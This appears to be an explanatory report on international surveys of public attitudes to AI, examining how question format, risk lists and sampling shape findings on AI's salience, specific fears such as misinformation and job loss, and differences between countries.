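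The issues candidates chose to campaign on are better evidence. Democrats with hard-line positions against data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In South Carolina, Annie Andrews unseated a Republican senator after running ads that nicknamed him after data centers. Campaigns have a strong incentive to spend money on messages that work, so these choices suggest they expected the issue to win votes. But they could be wrong, and they also campaigned in a year of high prices and concern about corruption.

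Comparing districts that had a planned data center with similar districts that had none would be more convincing, as would interviewing the same voters before and after the campaign. Data centers probably changed some votes in some places, but nobody has shown that they decided the election.

Even a proven effect would not confirm Public First's result, because people can oppose data centers without being concerned about AI development. They can object to their electricity bills, the noise or the loss of farmland and still use a chatbot every day. The South Carolina ads accused the senator of caring more about a data center than about the cost of living. On AI policy more generally, 51% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party, which doesn't suggest that many were choosing between the parties on that basis.

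### Problems that have yet to arrive

The low figures for AI are compatible with Public First's findings, because people can worry seriously about what might happen to them without considering it their country's main problem today. Gallup's surveys show both attitudes. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of American workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%. In September, when Gallup published that figure, 1% of Americans named technology as the country's most important problem and 1% named unemployment.

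The results for climate change are similar. In September, 1% of Americans named the environment, pollution or climate change as the top problem, and the median across Gallup's 107 countries was 3%. Yet 53% of British adults included climate change and the environment in the ONS list, where they did not have to rank it above the cost of living. The first two figures don't show that nearly everyone is indifferent to the climate, and the same caution applies to AI.

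When surveys ask an open-ended question about the present, people mostly name problems that have already begun. In October 2007, 22% of Americans named an economic problem as the most important one. Gallup found that 86% did in February 2009, after the financial crisis had spread to the wider economy. More recently, unemployment in Finland reached 10.3% in October 2025, and 17% of Finns named work as the country's biggest problem that year, about four times the median for high-income countries. If AI eventually causes large job losses, the share of people who name it could grow as fast, although many would probably say "unemployment" instead.

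An issue can become salient without causing actual harm. Gallup found that the share of people naming immigration had little to do with how many migrants a country has. In the UK, 21% named it, while people in several countries with similar migrant shares were much less concerned. Gallup attributes such differences to politics, history and the media. The American campaign against data centers could similarly make AI salient long before most voters have lost anything because of it.

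A weakness of this defence of Public First is that it could excuse almost any gap between the two kinds of survey. When asked about the future, people can say that a distant danger worries them without being willing to give up anything to prevent it. Governments may also give little attention to an issue that ranks below prices, healthcare and corruption whenever people have to choose, however many people call it a concern.

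A pollster could test this defence by repeating the experiment by Yeager and colleagues, in which more Americans named the environment when asked about the future. The pollster would ask about problems five years from now and count the answers that mention AI. If the share rose well above 1%, that would support the view that many people see AI as a coming problem. If it barely moved, the list of options would become a more likely explanation for Public First's result.

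## Surveys that rank long-term risks

The closest match to Public First's question about concerns is in a yearly survey that Ipsos runs for the French insurer AXA. Respondents choose several dangers from a list, and the question covers the next five to ten years, while Public First's covered the next five. AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026), published in October, has AI first among the people AXA calls experts and second among the public.

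### How AXA ranks risks

For the 2026 edition, 4,345 experts in 62 countries and regions and 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries ranked 20 risks by their potential impact on society. Ipsos' *Future Risks Survey 2025* (2025), which gives the previous year's results, explains the scoring. Each person picks five risks and ranks them. A risk earns five points for each first place, four for each second place and so on down to one for each fifth place, and the total determines its overall rank.

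A risk can therefore rank high without many people choosing it. Among 100 people, a risk that 15 put first gets 75 points, while one that 40 put fifth gets 40. AXA's summary gives AI's rank but not the share of people who chose it, so the result can't be compared with Public First's figure of one third. If people picked five of the 20 risks at random, about 25% of them would choose each one.

Ipsos recruits the public from online panels and fills quotas, so this part of the survey probably has the same weaknesses as Public First's. In 2025, 5,000 of the 23,000 respondents were American and 2,000 were German, with 1,000 from each of the other 16 places. The large American sample probably counts for more in the combined results, because the 2025 ranking for the Americas put cybersecurity ahead of pandemics, as the United States did, even though people in Brazil and Mexico put pandemics second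 and cybersecurity much lower. This extra weight would raise AI's combined ranking, since AI ranked sixth in the United States, tenth in Brazil and outside the top ten in Mexico.

The choice of risks also makes a high rank for AI more likely. AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2025) lists all 25 risks used that year, which range from climate change and pandemics to terrorism and financial instability. None is specifically about crime, poverty, immigration or the cost of living, which are among the most common answers when pollsters ask about today's problems. A high rank in this survey means people see AI as one of the most serious emerging risks, but they may still worry more about prices.

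AXA's results support two of Public First's three comparisons. In 2026, AXA's public respondents ranked AI above both energy risks and geopolitical instability. In 2025, AI ranked above energy risks but one place below geopolitical instability. The third comparison, with immigration, can't be checked in the same way. Coverage of Public First's survey gives no rank for climate change, but AXA's results suggest it would have ranked above AI if Public First's list included it. The surveys don't match exactly, since only eight of Public First's 15 countries were in AXA's 2025 public sample.

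The American results help to explain why AI ranks so low in polls about the present. Americans ranked it sixth out of 25 risks in AXA's 2025 survey, but a year later hardly any US voters picked it in Echelon Insights' poll on today's biggest issues. AXA's survey covered a longer period, had more choices and left out everyday issues, all of which could have contributed to the difference.

### AI's rise in the ranking

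| AI and big data | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank among experts | 10th | 14th | 4th | 4th | 4th | 1st |
| Rank among the public | below 10th | 19th | 11th | 10th | 7th | 2nd |

Experts worried about AI well before ChatGPT, ranking it sixth in both 2018 and 2019. It dropped out of their top ten in 2020, when pandemics jumped to first. They may not have become less worried about AI, because a risk can fall in a ranking when others rise.

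The jump in 2023 came at about the same time as the jumps in nervousness and concern that Ipsos and Pew found in their other surveys. AI has since climbed from 11th to second place in the public's ranking of risks, even though average nervousness about AI products has hardly changed.

The latest rise is harder to interpret because AXA shortened the list from 25 risks to 20. It also added social fragmentation, so it must have dropped or merged at least six risks. The 2025 list had several entries that overlapped with AI, including "risks related to smart and autonomous systems", "disruptive technologies" and "ethical risks regarding the use of technology". If AXA removed some of these, AI would have gained points without anyone becoming more worried. For example, someone who ranked autonomous systems third and AI fifth in 2025 gave AI one point. Without autonomous systems on the list, the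 same person might rank AI third and give it three points. The effect could be noticeable, since experts in the Americas ranked the ethical risks of technology eighth in 2025.

A different mix of regions, however, cannot explain AI's rise. In 2025, both experts and the public ranked cybersecurity above AI in all four of AXA's regions, so no combination of those results would have put AI ahead. In 2026, AI overtook cybersecurity in both groups. AI had also been climbing the public's ranking for several years before AXA shortened the list. Concern about AI has therefore probably grown, though perhaps by less than the jump from seventh to second suggests.

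Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026) attributes the experts' change of mind to the speed at which AI is transforming economies and to uncertainty about its effects. Of the experts who chose AI, 54% considered it a rapidly emerging risk, down slightly from 59% in 2024 and 56% in 2025, even though AI rose to first place. The explanation could still be right, because when more experts choose a risk, some of them will be less alarmed about its speed. Only 9% of the experts who chose AI thought that public authorities were well prepared for it, and in Europe only 3% did.

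### Experts and the public

"Experts" is a loose term for the first group. In 2025, 82% of them worked for AXA, which included all staff who replied, whatever their field. The company says they work mainly in risk management, but Ipsos's breakdown puts only 15% of the AXA employees in that field, with another 12% in distribution and marketing. AXA also sent the survey to clients and other contacts. Nearly half of these outside experts were insurance brokers, and only 3% worked in the technology sector.

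If the 2026 group was similar, its ranking reflects the worries of people in insurance more than the views of AI or climate specialists. Insurers have practical reasons to watch AI closely, since they may have to pay when a client's AI system causes damage. AI also rose from tenth to second in a 2026 ranking of business risks by another insurer, Allianz (2026), with 32% of respondents choosing it.

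For its 2026 *Global Risk Report*, the United Nations asked 1,300 people in 155 countries, including people outside the insurance industry, about 28 risks. Concern about AI and other new technologies had risen sharply, but respondents still ranked failure to act on climate change as the most important risk.

In 2023, AI jumped to fourth place among experts in AXA's survey but only 11th among the public, and AXA (2023) wrote that it was "alarming experts more than the public". The gap has since shrunk from seven places to three in 2025 and one in 2026. One likely reason is that many AXA employees encountered AI at work before most people did. A one-place gap doesn't mean that the groups are equally worried, because the ranks don't show how many points separate AI from climate change in either group.

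Some press reports blurred the distinction between the experts' ranking and the public's. Intelligent Insurer's *AI overtakes climate change as top global threat* left the experts out of its headline, though it mentioned them in the line beneath. Two weeks later, Chaiyaporn (2026) wrote in *AI Fears Overtake Climate as Top Concern Globally* that AI had "officially overtaken global warming as the primary concern for citizens". But in AXA's figures for the public, climate change still ranks first, both overall and in every age group.

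### Rating problems and choosing between them

The research firm GlobeScan asks people to rate each global problem on a list as very serious, somewhat serious, not very serious or not at all serious. It then asks which are most important to address. GlobeScan's *Climate Change, Conflict, and Poverty Emerge* reports the results for 33 markets, including all 15 countries Public First surveyed.

War and conflict, climate change and extreme poverty form a top tier, as the only problems that people consistently both rate as very serious and choose as among the most urgent. People also rated "the dangers of artificial intelligence", but AI is not in this tier. In its commentary, GlobeScan gives no figure for AI among all adults and says only that people widely recognise problems outside the top tier as serious but are less likely to make them a priority.

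Ratings and choices can diverge because a person can rate every problem on a list as very serious but has to leave some out when choosing among them. Suppose that 70 people out of 100 rate war as very serious and 45 say the same of AI. If 40 of those 45 consider war more urgent, AI gets only five votes when everyone has to choose one problem. AI then looks almost two-thirds as alarming as war in the ratings but like a minor issue in the choices. Both results are correct, because the ratings count everyone who considers AI very serious, while the choices count only those who consider it the most urgent problem.

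Ratings measure how strongly people feel about each problem, and a new war doesn't automatically lower the ratings of other problems. But people in some cultures are readier than others to pick the strongest answer on a scale, which makes ratings hard to compare between countries. Asking people to choose from a list reduces this difficulty because everyone has to set priorities, but the result depends on which other problems are listed. Public First and AXA both report choices, so neither measures how worried people are about AI in absolute terms.

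Timing could explain much of the difference between GlobeScan's result and AI's second place in AXA's 2026 survey. GlobeScan interviewed people in July and August 2025, just after the interviews for AXA's 2025 edition, in which the public ranked AI seventh. That ranking is consistent with GlobeScan's finding that AI was outside the top tier. The lists also differ, as GlobeScan's includes extreme poverty and AXA's 2025 list did not. GlobeScan also asks about problems "to address", and some people may consider AI dangerous without thinking the world has to deal with it yet.

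### Hopeful countries that see danger

GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* gives country figures on AI for Generation Z, people born from about the late 1990s onwards, drawn from a survey of 31,960 people. The shares rating the dangers of AI as "very serious" were highest in India and the United States, at 40% each.

But in Public First's survey, India was among the most hopeful countries about AI's effect on society, and the United States was among the least hopeful. Excitement about AI products in Ipsos's 2025 figures, which cover adults of all ages, also has little connection with how many young people see serious danger.

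| | Excited about AI products, all adults (Ipsos) | Dangers of AI "very serious", Generation Z (GlobeScan) |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 80% | 39% |
| Thailand | 79% | 12% |
| India | 65% | 40% |
| Japan | 46% | 12% |
| United States | 38% | 40% |
| Sweden | 34% | 18% |

Indonesians and Thais were about equally excited about AI, but young Indonesians were three times as likely as young Thais to see its dangers as very serious. Young Swedes were less than half as likely as young Americans to see them that way, though few people in either country were excited about AI. A young Indian may expect AI to bring better jobs and medicine and also believe it could do great harm if people misuse it.

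The samples of young people are small. GlobeScan interviewed about 970 people per market, so if a fifth of them belonged to Generation Z, the margin of error on a share of 40% is about seven points. That is too wide to rank India, the United States and Indonesia, but the gap between any of them and Japan is far too large to be chance. Some of that gap could still come from differences in how readily people in different countries choose the strongest answer. Young people's views may also differ from their parents', as Pew found in the United States.

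The regional results from AXA's survey of the public show the same pattern, and they don't rely on a rating scale. In 2025, AI ranked fifth in AXA's Asia-Pacific sample, which covered China, Japan and Hong Kong, seventh in Africa and ninth in Europe. Europeans ranked social tensions, geopolitical instability, terrorism and energy risks higher, which pushed AI down their list. They are no more relaxed about AI, since Ipsos found them about as nervous as people in Asia and less excited.

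GlobeScan's figures for the 15 countries in Public First's survey average 32% in the seven emerging economies and 27% in the eight advanced ones, even though people in the emerging economies are generally more hopeful about AI. If older adults answer similarly, the share naming AI as a concern in Public First's survey could be as high in India or Indonesia as in Britain or Canada, and its overall figure of a third would not depend on pessimism in rich countries.

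## What people fear from AI

A third of Public First's respondents ranked "AI development" among their top concerns, but that option doesn't specify a harm. Someone who chose it could have been thinking of a fake video, a lost job or a machine that nobody can switch off. When researchers ask about these harms separately, most of them worry people, but to different degrees.

### Sixteen concerns compared

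In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about 16 possible harms from AI. According to Travis M.'s *Study Report*, the team searched the internet for worries about AI and added some that it had heard people express. It recruited participants through its own platform, Positly. Participants saw the concerns one at a time, in random order, and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned").

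Misinformation, including deepfakes, ranked first among people's fears about AI, followed by scams and manipulation, then the use of AI for authoritarian control. Job losses came fourth. The next three were concentration of power, autonomous weapons and humans ceding more and more control to AI. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in every field, came 13th, just below people passing off AI's work as their own. Low-quality AI content, relationships with chatbots and the possible suffering of AI systems came last.

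Many of these concerns scored too close together to rank reliably. The top three scored clearly higher than everything from fifth place down, and AI suffering scored clearly lower than the rest, but another sample could easily reorder the concerns in the middle. All except AI suffering averaged more than 2, or "somewhat concerned", so although people worry less about superintelligence than about scams, they don't dismiss it.

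An average can also hide a frightened minority. A harm that half the participants rate 4 and half rate 0 has the same average as one that everyone rates 2. The first would probably lead more people to name AI as a top concern, because half the participants are extremely worried about it.

People who worried about one harm tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between two concerns was 0.48, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. These two results are nearly equivalent. If every pair of the 16 concerns had a correlation of exactly 0.48, the main factor would account for (1 + 15 × 0.48)/16, or 51%, of the variation. Travis M. presents them as separate evidence for a general level of concern about AI.

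If that general concern is real, many of the third who chose AI in Public First's survey are probably worried about several things at once, rather than split into separate camps that fear either for their jobs or superintelligence. However, some of the correlation may come from how people use rating scales, since a person who tends to pick high numbers will look worried about everything.

About half the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each harm, while the others also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence ended with the possible end of all life on Earth. The longer descriptions raised average concern by only 0.14 points, which could be due to chance. Vivid details evidently didn't change people's answers much, though with about 200 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect.

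The sample is small and may not be typical of Americans, because 74% of participants said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI. The list also left out the effects of data centers on the environment and nearby communities, which became a campaign issue within a year. By June 2026, according to Dahlkamp, Public First found that Americans were increasingly worried about the resources AI consumes.

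Before seeing the list, 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, but only 35% about its effects on their own lives. Just 2.4% were more concerned for themselves than for society. Polls of British workers about jobs show the same gap.

### Jobs and unrest in Britain

For King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the polling company Opinium surveyed four samples in April 2026: 2,000 members of the UK public, 1,002 people aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university students and 506 senior decision-makers at businesses with more than ten employees. The figures for workers come from the 1,215 people in the public sample who had jobs. The last row of the table is calculated from the published shares.

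| April 2026 | Public | Workers | Ages 16 to 29 | Students | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about the economic impact of job losses from AI | 69% | 69% | 69% | 68% | 63% |
| AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates | 57% | 54% | 56% | 55% | 37% |
| AI will create at least as many jobs as it eliminates | 17% | 21% | 22% | 33% | 49% |
| AI will eliminate jobs so fast that it causes civil unrest | 22% | 23% | 28% | 34% | 10% |
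| Expect unrest, among those who gave a view | 32% | 32% | 35% | 38% | 11% |

Students were the group most likely to expect civil unrest, though they were more hopeful about AI than the public in other ways. Among students, 43% thought AI was positive for humanity, compared with 24% of the public. The gap on unrest arises partly because only 10% of students said they didn't know, compared with 31% of the public. Among people who gave a view, it shrinks from 12 points to about six. The same adjustment makes students less pessimistic than the public about jobs, with 63% of students and 77% of the public expecting far more losses than gains.

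Students have more reason than most people to worry about entry-level work, and 62% of them expected AI to replace more than a quarter of entry-level roles within three years, compared with 45% of workers and 44% of the public. Only 26% of employers did, but Opinium asked them about their own organisations rather than the whole economy.

In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. When Opinium asked how likely this was, 59% of employers thought it at least fairly likely, as did 56% of the public. Employers' forecasts for their own organisations were less pessimistic, partly because those forecasts covered a shorter period and were not limited to office work. But employers also seem to expect the worst cuts to happen at other organisations.

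Workers were more likely to worry about the wider economic impact of job losses (69%) than about AI replacing them personally (38%). Graduates were more worried about being replaced than non-graduates, by 45% to 34%. YouGov found a wider gap in an August 2025 survey of nine Western countries. Across those countries, 45% to 66% of people expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, but only 16% to 27% of workers were worried about their current job.

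These fears have some basis in what companies are already doing. Desmarais reports in *Mass unemployment, civil unrest* that 22% of the employers said they had already reduced hiring or cut positions because of AI. People also doubt that they will share in the gains. In the public sample, 65% expected the economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, as did 58% of employers. Among the public, 7% expected society to share the benefits fairly.

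The civil unrest figure needs some caution because the questionnaire suggested the idea to respondents. The survey is also about work, so it can't show whether Britons fear unemployment more than deepfakes or a loss of control over AI.

### Everyday and catastrophic fears

*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) describes a survey by the polling company Morning Consult, which asked 1,048 US adults on 6 May 2026 which of 16 negative statements about American AI companies they agreed with. The top two were that the companies' products "have been used to spread misinformation or fake content" (39%) and that they threaten people's jobs (38%). A third agreed that the companies collect and misuse personal data. Only 20% saw a real risk that the products would end human civilization, which tied for the least agreement of any statement.

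Several of the statements resemble concerns in the Clearer Thinking study.

| | Rank out of 16 for concern (Travis M.) | Share agreeing with a similar statement (Laughlin) |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 1st | 39% |
| Surveillance and authoritarian control | 3rd | 30% |
| Job losses | 4th | 38% |
| Harm to creative work | 9th | 32% |
| Superintelligence or the end of civilization | 13th | 20% |
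| Unhealthy relationships with AI | 15th | 31% |

Misinformation comes first in both rankings, and the most extreme danger, the end of civilization, ranks low in both. The rankings differ most clearly on relationships with chatbots, probably because a person can agree that other people are becoming too attached to chatbots without worrying about it. People also agree more readily about harms that have already happened. They can accept that AI has been used to make fake content without being afraid of it, while many will consider the end of civilization an unproven prediction.

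Laughlin calls misinformation, jobs and privacy the public's "top concerns", which goes slightly beyond what the statements measured. Another survey question better supports including privacy. Asked about AI's impact over the next five years, Americans were most negative about privacy, with a net score of −24, followed by democracy and elections (−16) and children and young people (−14). Job opportunities "for people like you" scored −8, another sign that people worry more about work in general than about their own prospects.

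Still, 20% is a large share for a statement this extreme. More Americans believe that AI could end civilization than agree that the leaders of AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy (12%).

Other studies find that extinction is a minority fear. YouGov asked people in its nine countries to pick the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Between 9% and 16% put robots or AI in their top three, while 53% to 65% included nuclear war. Since people had to choose between causes, this doesn't show how dangerous they consider AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. That doesn't necessarily mean people fear existential risk less, since they can fear a danger and still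 see nothing useful they could do about it.

### Would open questions give a different answer?

These results seem to conflict with Public First's survey, in which many people feared that AI "takes control", according to Zhang and Johnson. This may be because Public First let people answer in their own words, while the American studies gave them a list.

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports on a June 2025 survey of 5,023 US adults that included open-ended questions. According to Pew's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, 57% rated AI's risks to society as high, and Pew asked people to explain their rating. New Space Economy (2025) lists the most common reasons among those who saw high risks: the erosion of human abilities and connections (27%), less accurate information (18%), loss of human control (17%), malicious use (11%)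 and job losses (9%).

Loss of control was almost twice as common as job losses in these answers, although jobs ranked higher in both American studies that used lists, by Clearer Thinking and Morning Consult. Neither list included the fear that AI would make people lazier or worse at thinking, which was part of the most common answer to Pew's open question.

However, open questions do not always bring out fears of catastrophe. In December 2025 Anthropic invited users of its chatbot Claude to an interview about AI, conducted by a version of Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. AI Scroll's *What 81,000 People Want from AI* ranks unreliable answers as the leading concern (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%) and human autonomy and agency (21.9%). Existential risk came to 6.7%. The participants had chosen to use an AI product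 and to talk to it about their worries, so they were probably less fearful than the public.

| | Format | Catastrophe or loss of control | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Open question, Americans who see high risks | 17% (loss of control) | 9% |
| AI Scroll, on Anthropic's study | Open interview, Claude users | 6.7% (existential risk) | 22.3% |
| Laughlin | List of statements, US adults | 20% (end of civilization) | 38% |

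The format alone can't explain this pattern, since the two open-ended studies ranked jobs and the more extreme danger in opposite orders. What the researchers counted under each fear seems to matter at least as much. Losing control of AI could mean extinction, but it could also mean that software decides who gets a loan or a job and nobody can overrule it. Anthropic's study may have counted some fears of this second kind under autonomy and agency, a category more than three times as common as existential risk. Clearer Thinking's participants ranked ceding control to AI seventh and superintelligence 13th on the same list.

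A Public First respondent who wrote that AI "takes control" could have been picturing either a machine uprising or a gradual loss of human choice. Popular images of AI mix the two. When *UK Compass* asked people in Britain to describe AI in their own words, they spoke of brains, machines, monsters and fakes.

The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. In Pew's survey, 17% of the 57% who saw high risks mentioned loss of control, which is about 10% of all adults. If the same share of Public First's respondents had described AI taking control, that would be about 1,800 people. A journalist could call that "many" even if the public worried more about misinformation and jobs.

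### Fears outside Britain and the United States

Most of the evidence comparing different fears about AI is American or British. People elsewhere clearly worry about job losses too, as Lippert found in 37 countries, but it is harder to tell how that worry compares with others in places such as Nigeria, Indonesia or Mexico.

The broadest comparison comes from the International Social Survey Programme, a collaboration of research institutes that ask the same questions in many countries. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports the results of its 2024 survey for 29 countries. About six in ten adults worried that AI would take over many jobs people do now, 57% would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, and about half would be uncomfortable having a robot operate on them. The Philippines had the highest concern on all three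 measures, while people in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than most with driverless cars and robotic surgery.

The Philippine result is surprising because, in Pew's 2026 survey, Filipinos most often answered "not sure" when asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs. Both results can be true, since someone can worry about the jobs AI will take without knowing how many it will create. None of the three measures covers misinformation, privacy or loss of control, so they can't show whether Filipinos rank their fears in the same order as Americans.

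Anthropic's interviews covered far more countries, but only Claude users. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Unreliability Top Concern Among Users, Reveals Anthropic Study*, concern about jobs and the economy predicted users' overall attitude to AI better than any other concern, although more users mentioned unreliable answers. The most commonly mentioned fear is therefore not necessarily the one that turns people against AI.

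## Why attitudes to AI differ between countries

In Public First's survey, people in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most hopeful about AI's effect on society, while people in the United States and Canada were the most pessimistic. Possible reasons include differences in people's hopes for the economy, the work they do, their age, their experience with AI and their trust in government. Some of the gap may come from how pollsters select respondents and word questions.

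### How much countries matter

Nationality is a poor guide to what any one person thinks about AI. Using 29-country data from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), Bautista and colleagues calculate that differences between countries account for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes, while differences between people in the same country account for the rest.

An invented example shows how to calculate the share of variation in worry about AI that lies between countries. Of 100 people in each country, 40 worry about AI in country A and 60 in country B. Each worried person scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. Across all 200 people, the average is 0.5 and the variance (the average squared distance from the average) is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Within each country, the variance is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. The difference between the countries accounts for the remaining 0.01, which is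 4% of the total.

A gap of 20 percentage points between countries accounts for only 4% of the variation in worry. Someone guessing whether a stranger is worried would be right half the time without knowing the stranger's country, and 60% of the time after learning it.

The real national averages lie even further apart. The share of adults who worry that AI and other machines will take over many jobs runs from about 43% in Finland to 82% in the Philippines, with an average of about 60%. Bautista and colleagues used a statistical model for yes/no answers, for which the usual formula is

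share between countries = τ² / (τ² + π²/3)

where τ measures how widely countries differ in their log-odds of worry (the logarithm of the number of worried people divided by the number of others), and π²/3, about 3.29, represents the variation among individuals. A share of 6% gives a τ of about 0.46. If 60% of people worry in the average country, about 95% of countries would then fall between 38% and 79%. A small share of the variation and a wide range of averages are fully compatible.

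Older data give the same result. *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) analysed a Pew phone survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies from December 2019 to March 2020. Among people who took a side, the share calling AI good for society ranged from 43% in France to 85% in India, but the economy a person lived in explained only 5 to 7% of the variation.

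These percentages probably understate the role of countries, because careless and hesitant answers count as differences between individuals. Timing could inflate that role in the ISSP data. The interviews ran from late 2022 to early 2026, and Ipsos and Pew both found a jump in unease about AI in 2023, so part of the gap between two countries may come from when people were interviewed.

### Emerging and advanced economies

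The best-known national difference is between richer and poorer countries. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG.

| | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI systems | 57% | 39% |
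| Use AI regularly | 80% | 58% |
| Believe they can use AI effectively | about 75% | about 50% |
| Have had training or education in AI | about 50% | about 33% |
| Think the benefits outweigh the risks | about 50% | 38% |

People in emerging economies tend to be more positive about AI than people in advanced economies, even after controlling for age and education. Israel, Norway, Singapore, Switzerland and Latvia are exceptions, as rich countries with comparatively high trust in AI.

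The gap between emerging and richer economies doesn't appear in every survey. In the 2019–20 data, an average of 64% of respondents called AI good for society in both the four emerging economies (Brazil, India, Malaysia and Russia) and the 16 richer ones. The most favourable places were India, Singapore, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, so the divide then was between parts of Asia and most other places.

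A newer survey also shows little difference by wealth. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, use World Values Survey responses from 40,960 people in 24 countries on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Fieldwork began in 2024 or 2025, depending on the country. They group the countries by values rather than income, but the groups happen to separate most of the rich countries from the others.

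| Countries | Call AI good, among those who took a side |
|---|---|
| Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 65.7% |
| Bolivia, Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Guatemala, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa | 57.3% |
| Andorra, Canada, Greece, Japan, Singapore, Slovakia, Sweden, Taiwan, Thailand, United States | 61.0% |

The first 14 countries average just under 60%, slightly less than the last ten, all of which are rich except Thailand. These figures exclude people with no opinion, including the 12% of all respondents who had not heard of AI. People with no opinion were more common in the first two groups. If they are counted as not favourable, the favourable shares fall to roughly 54%, 50% and 57%.

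People without an opinion may also partly explain the gap Pew finds. Concerns about AI are "especially widespread in high-income countries", according to a chapter title in the report by Lippert. Pew's percentages include people who gave no answer. In a rich country, for example, 40% might be mainly concerned, 20% mainly excited and 40% equally both, while in a poorer country the figures might be 30%, 15% and 30%, with 25% not answering. Concern would be ten points higher in the rich country, although in both countries twice as many people would be concerned as excited.

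The survey questions also measure different attitudes. Some measure trust in a chatbot's output, others concern about AI in daily life or the belief that AI is good for humanity. People in poorer countries are clearly more positive on some of these, but not on all.

### Economic outlook

People who think AI will make their country richer have a reason to welcome it. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI offers larger relative gains to people in emerging economies, who may see it as a way to speed up progress and improve their quality of life. They present this as a possible explanation and did not test it.

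According to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025), the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tend to be those where most people think it will benefit the economy.

However, this compares one opinion about AI with another. Someone who likes AI will probably expect it to help the economy, medicine and much else, so the two answers would correlate even if economic hopes had no influence on excitement. A better test would be to ask people about economic prospects without mentioning AI, for example whether they expect their children to be better off than they are, and then check whether the answers predict attitudes to AI.

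Economic hope may help explain why attitudes to AI differ between countries, but hope for a fairer economy does not, because few people expect AI to narrow the gap between rich and poor. The share who do was highest in Pakistan, at 24%, and no more than 10% in most countries, according to АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report on Pew's 2026 survey.

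### Office jobs

Today's AI systems write, translate, program and summarise. These tasks make up a larger share of work in rich countries than in poor ones, so office workers in rich countries may feel more threatened by AI than farmers or builders elsewhere.

Zhang and Johnson write that concerns about AI replacing white-collar and entry-level jobs are especially acute in advanced economies. Pew's 2026 survey broadly fits this pattern, with people in high-income countries more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect job losses (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*).

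Individual countries fit less well. In Pew's survey, 68% of Greeks expected fewer jobs, compared with 61% of Britons and 60% of French people, although Greece depends more on tourism and farming. Finland has a highly educated workforce but the lowest worry about jobs in the ISSP data. The Philippines has the highest, but AI could threaten its large call-centre industry, so exposure may partly explain the worry there.

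The ISSP question is also an imperfect test because it combines "machines, computer programmes, and Artificial Intelligence", so a factory worker who fears robots would count as worried. The questionnaire, ISSP's *Digital Societies I*, dates from August 2023, when few people had used a chatbot at work.

Even a perfect match would explain only part of the difference in attitudes, since many South Koreans expect AI to cut jobs but are not mainly concerned about it. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to compare office and manual workers within each country, then check whether the gap between countries shrinks among people in similar jobs. The Melbourne study controls for age and education but does not make these comparisons, and neither does later work on the same data.

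### Age

Emerging economies have younger populations, and young people tend to take up new technology faster. In some countries, the generations differ widely in their attitudes to AI. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 59% of Greeks aged 50 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 18% of those under 35.

Greece is unusual, though. Across 32 countries, Ipsos (2026) found that 56% of people under 35 are excited about AI products, only five points above the average for all ages. If everyone in Europe were under 35 and the same difference applied there, excitement in Ipsos's 2025 figures would rise from 42% to about 47%, still below the 65% in Asia-Pacific. People under 35 are also the most likely to be nervous, at 52%.

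Researchers can also compare people of similar ages in different countries. In an analysis carried by allAfrica (2026), Anna Barford, Anthony Mugeere and Giulia Occhini report on a survey in ten African and South Asian countries. Young people there seemed more optimistic than young people in the West about what AI could do for their work and social lives. Differences in how many young people each country has cannot explain a gap between people of the same age.

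Age is one of the weaker explanations. Rice and Wu found that it barely predicted a person's opinion in 2019–20, and the gap in the Melbourne study remains after controlling for age. АПН reports that the recent growth in concern comes from young people, most noticeably in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia, so age may come to explain even less.

### Use of AI

People who use AI may find that it helps them and so come to fear it less. This could explain why people in emerging economies, who report using it more, also trust it more.

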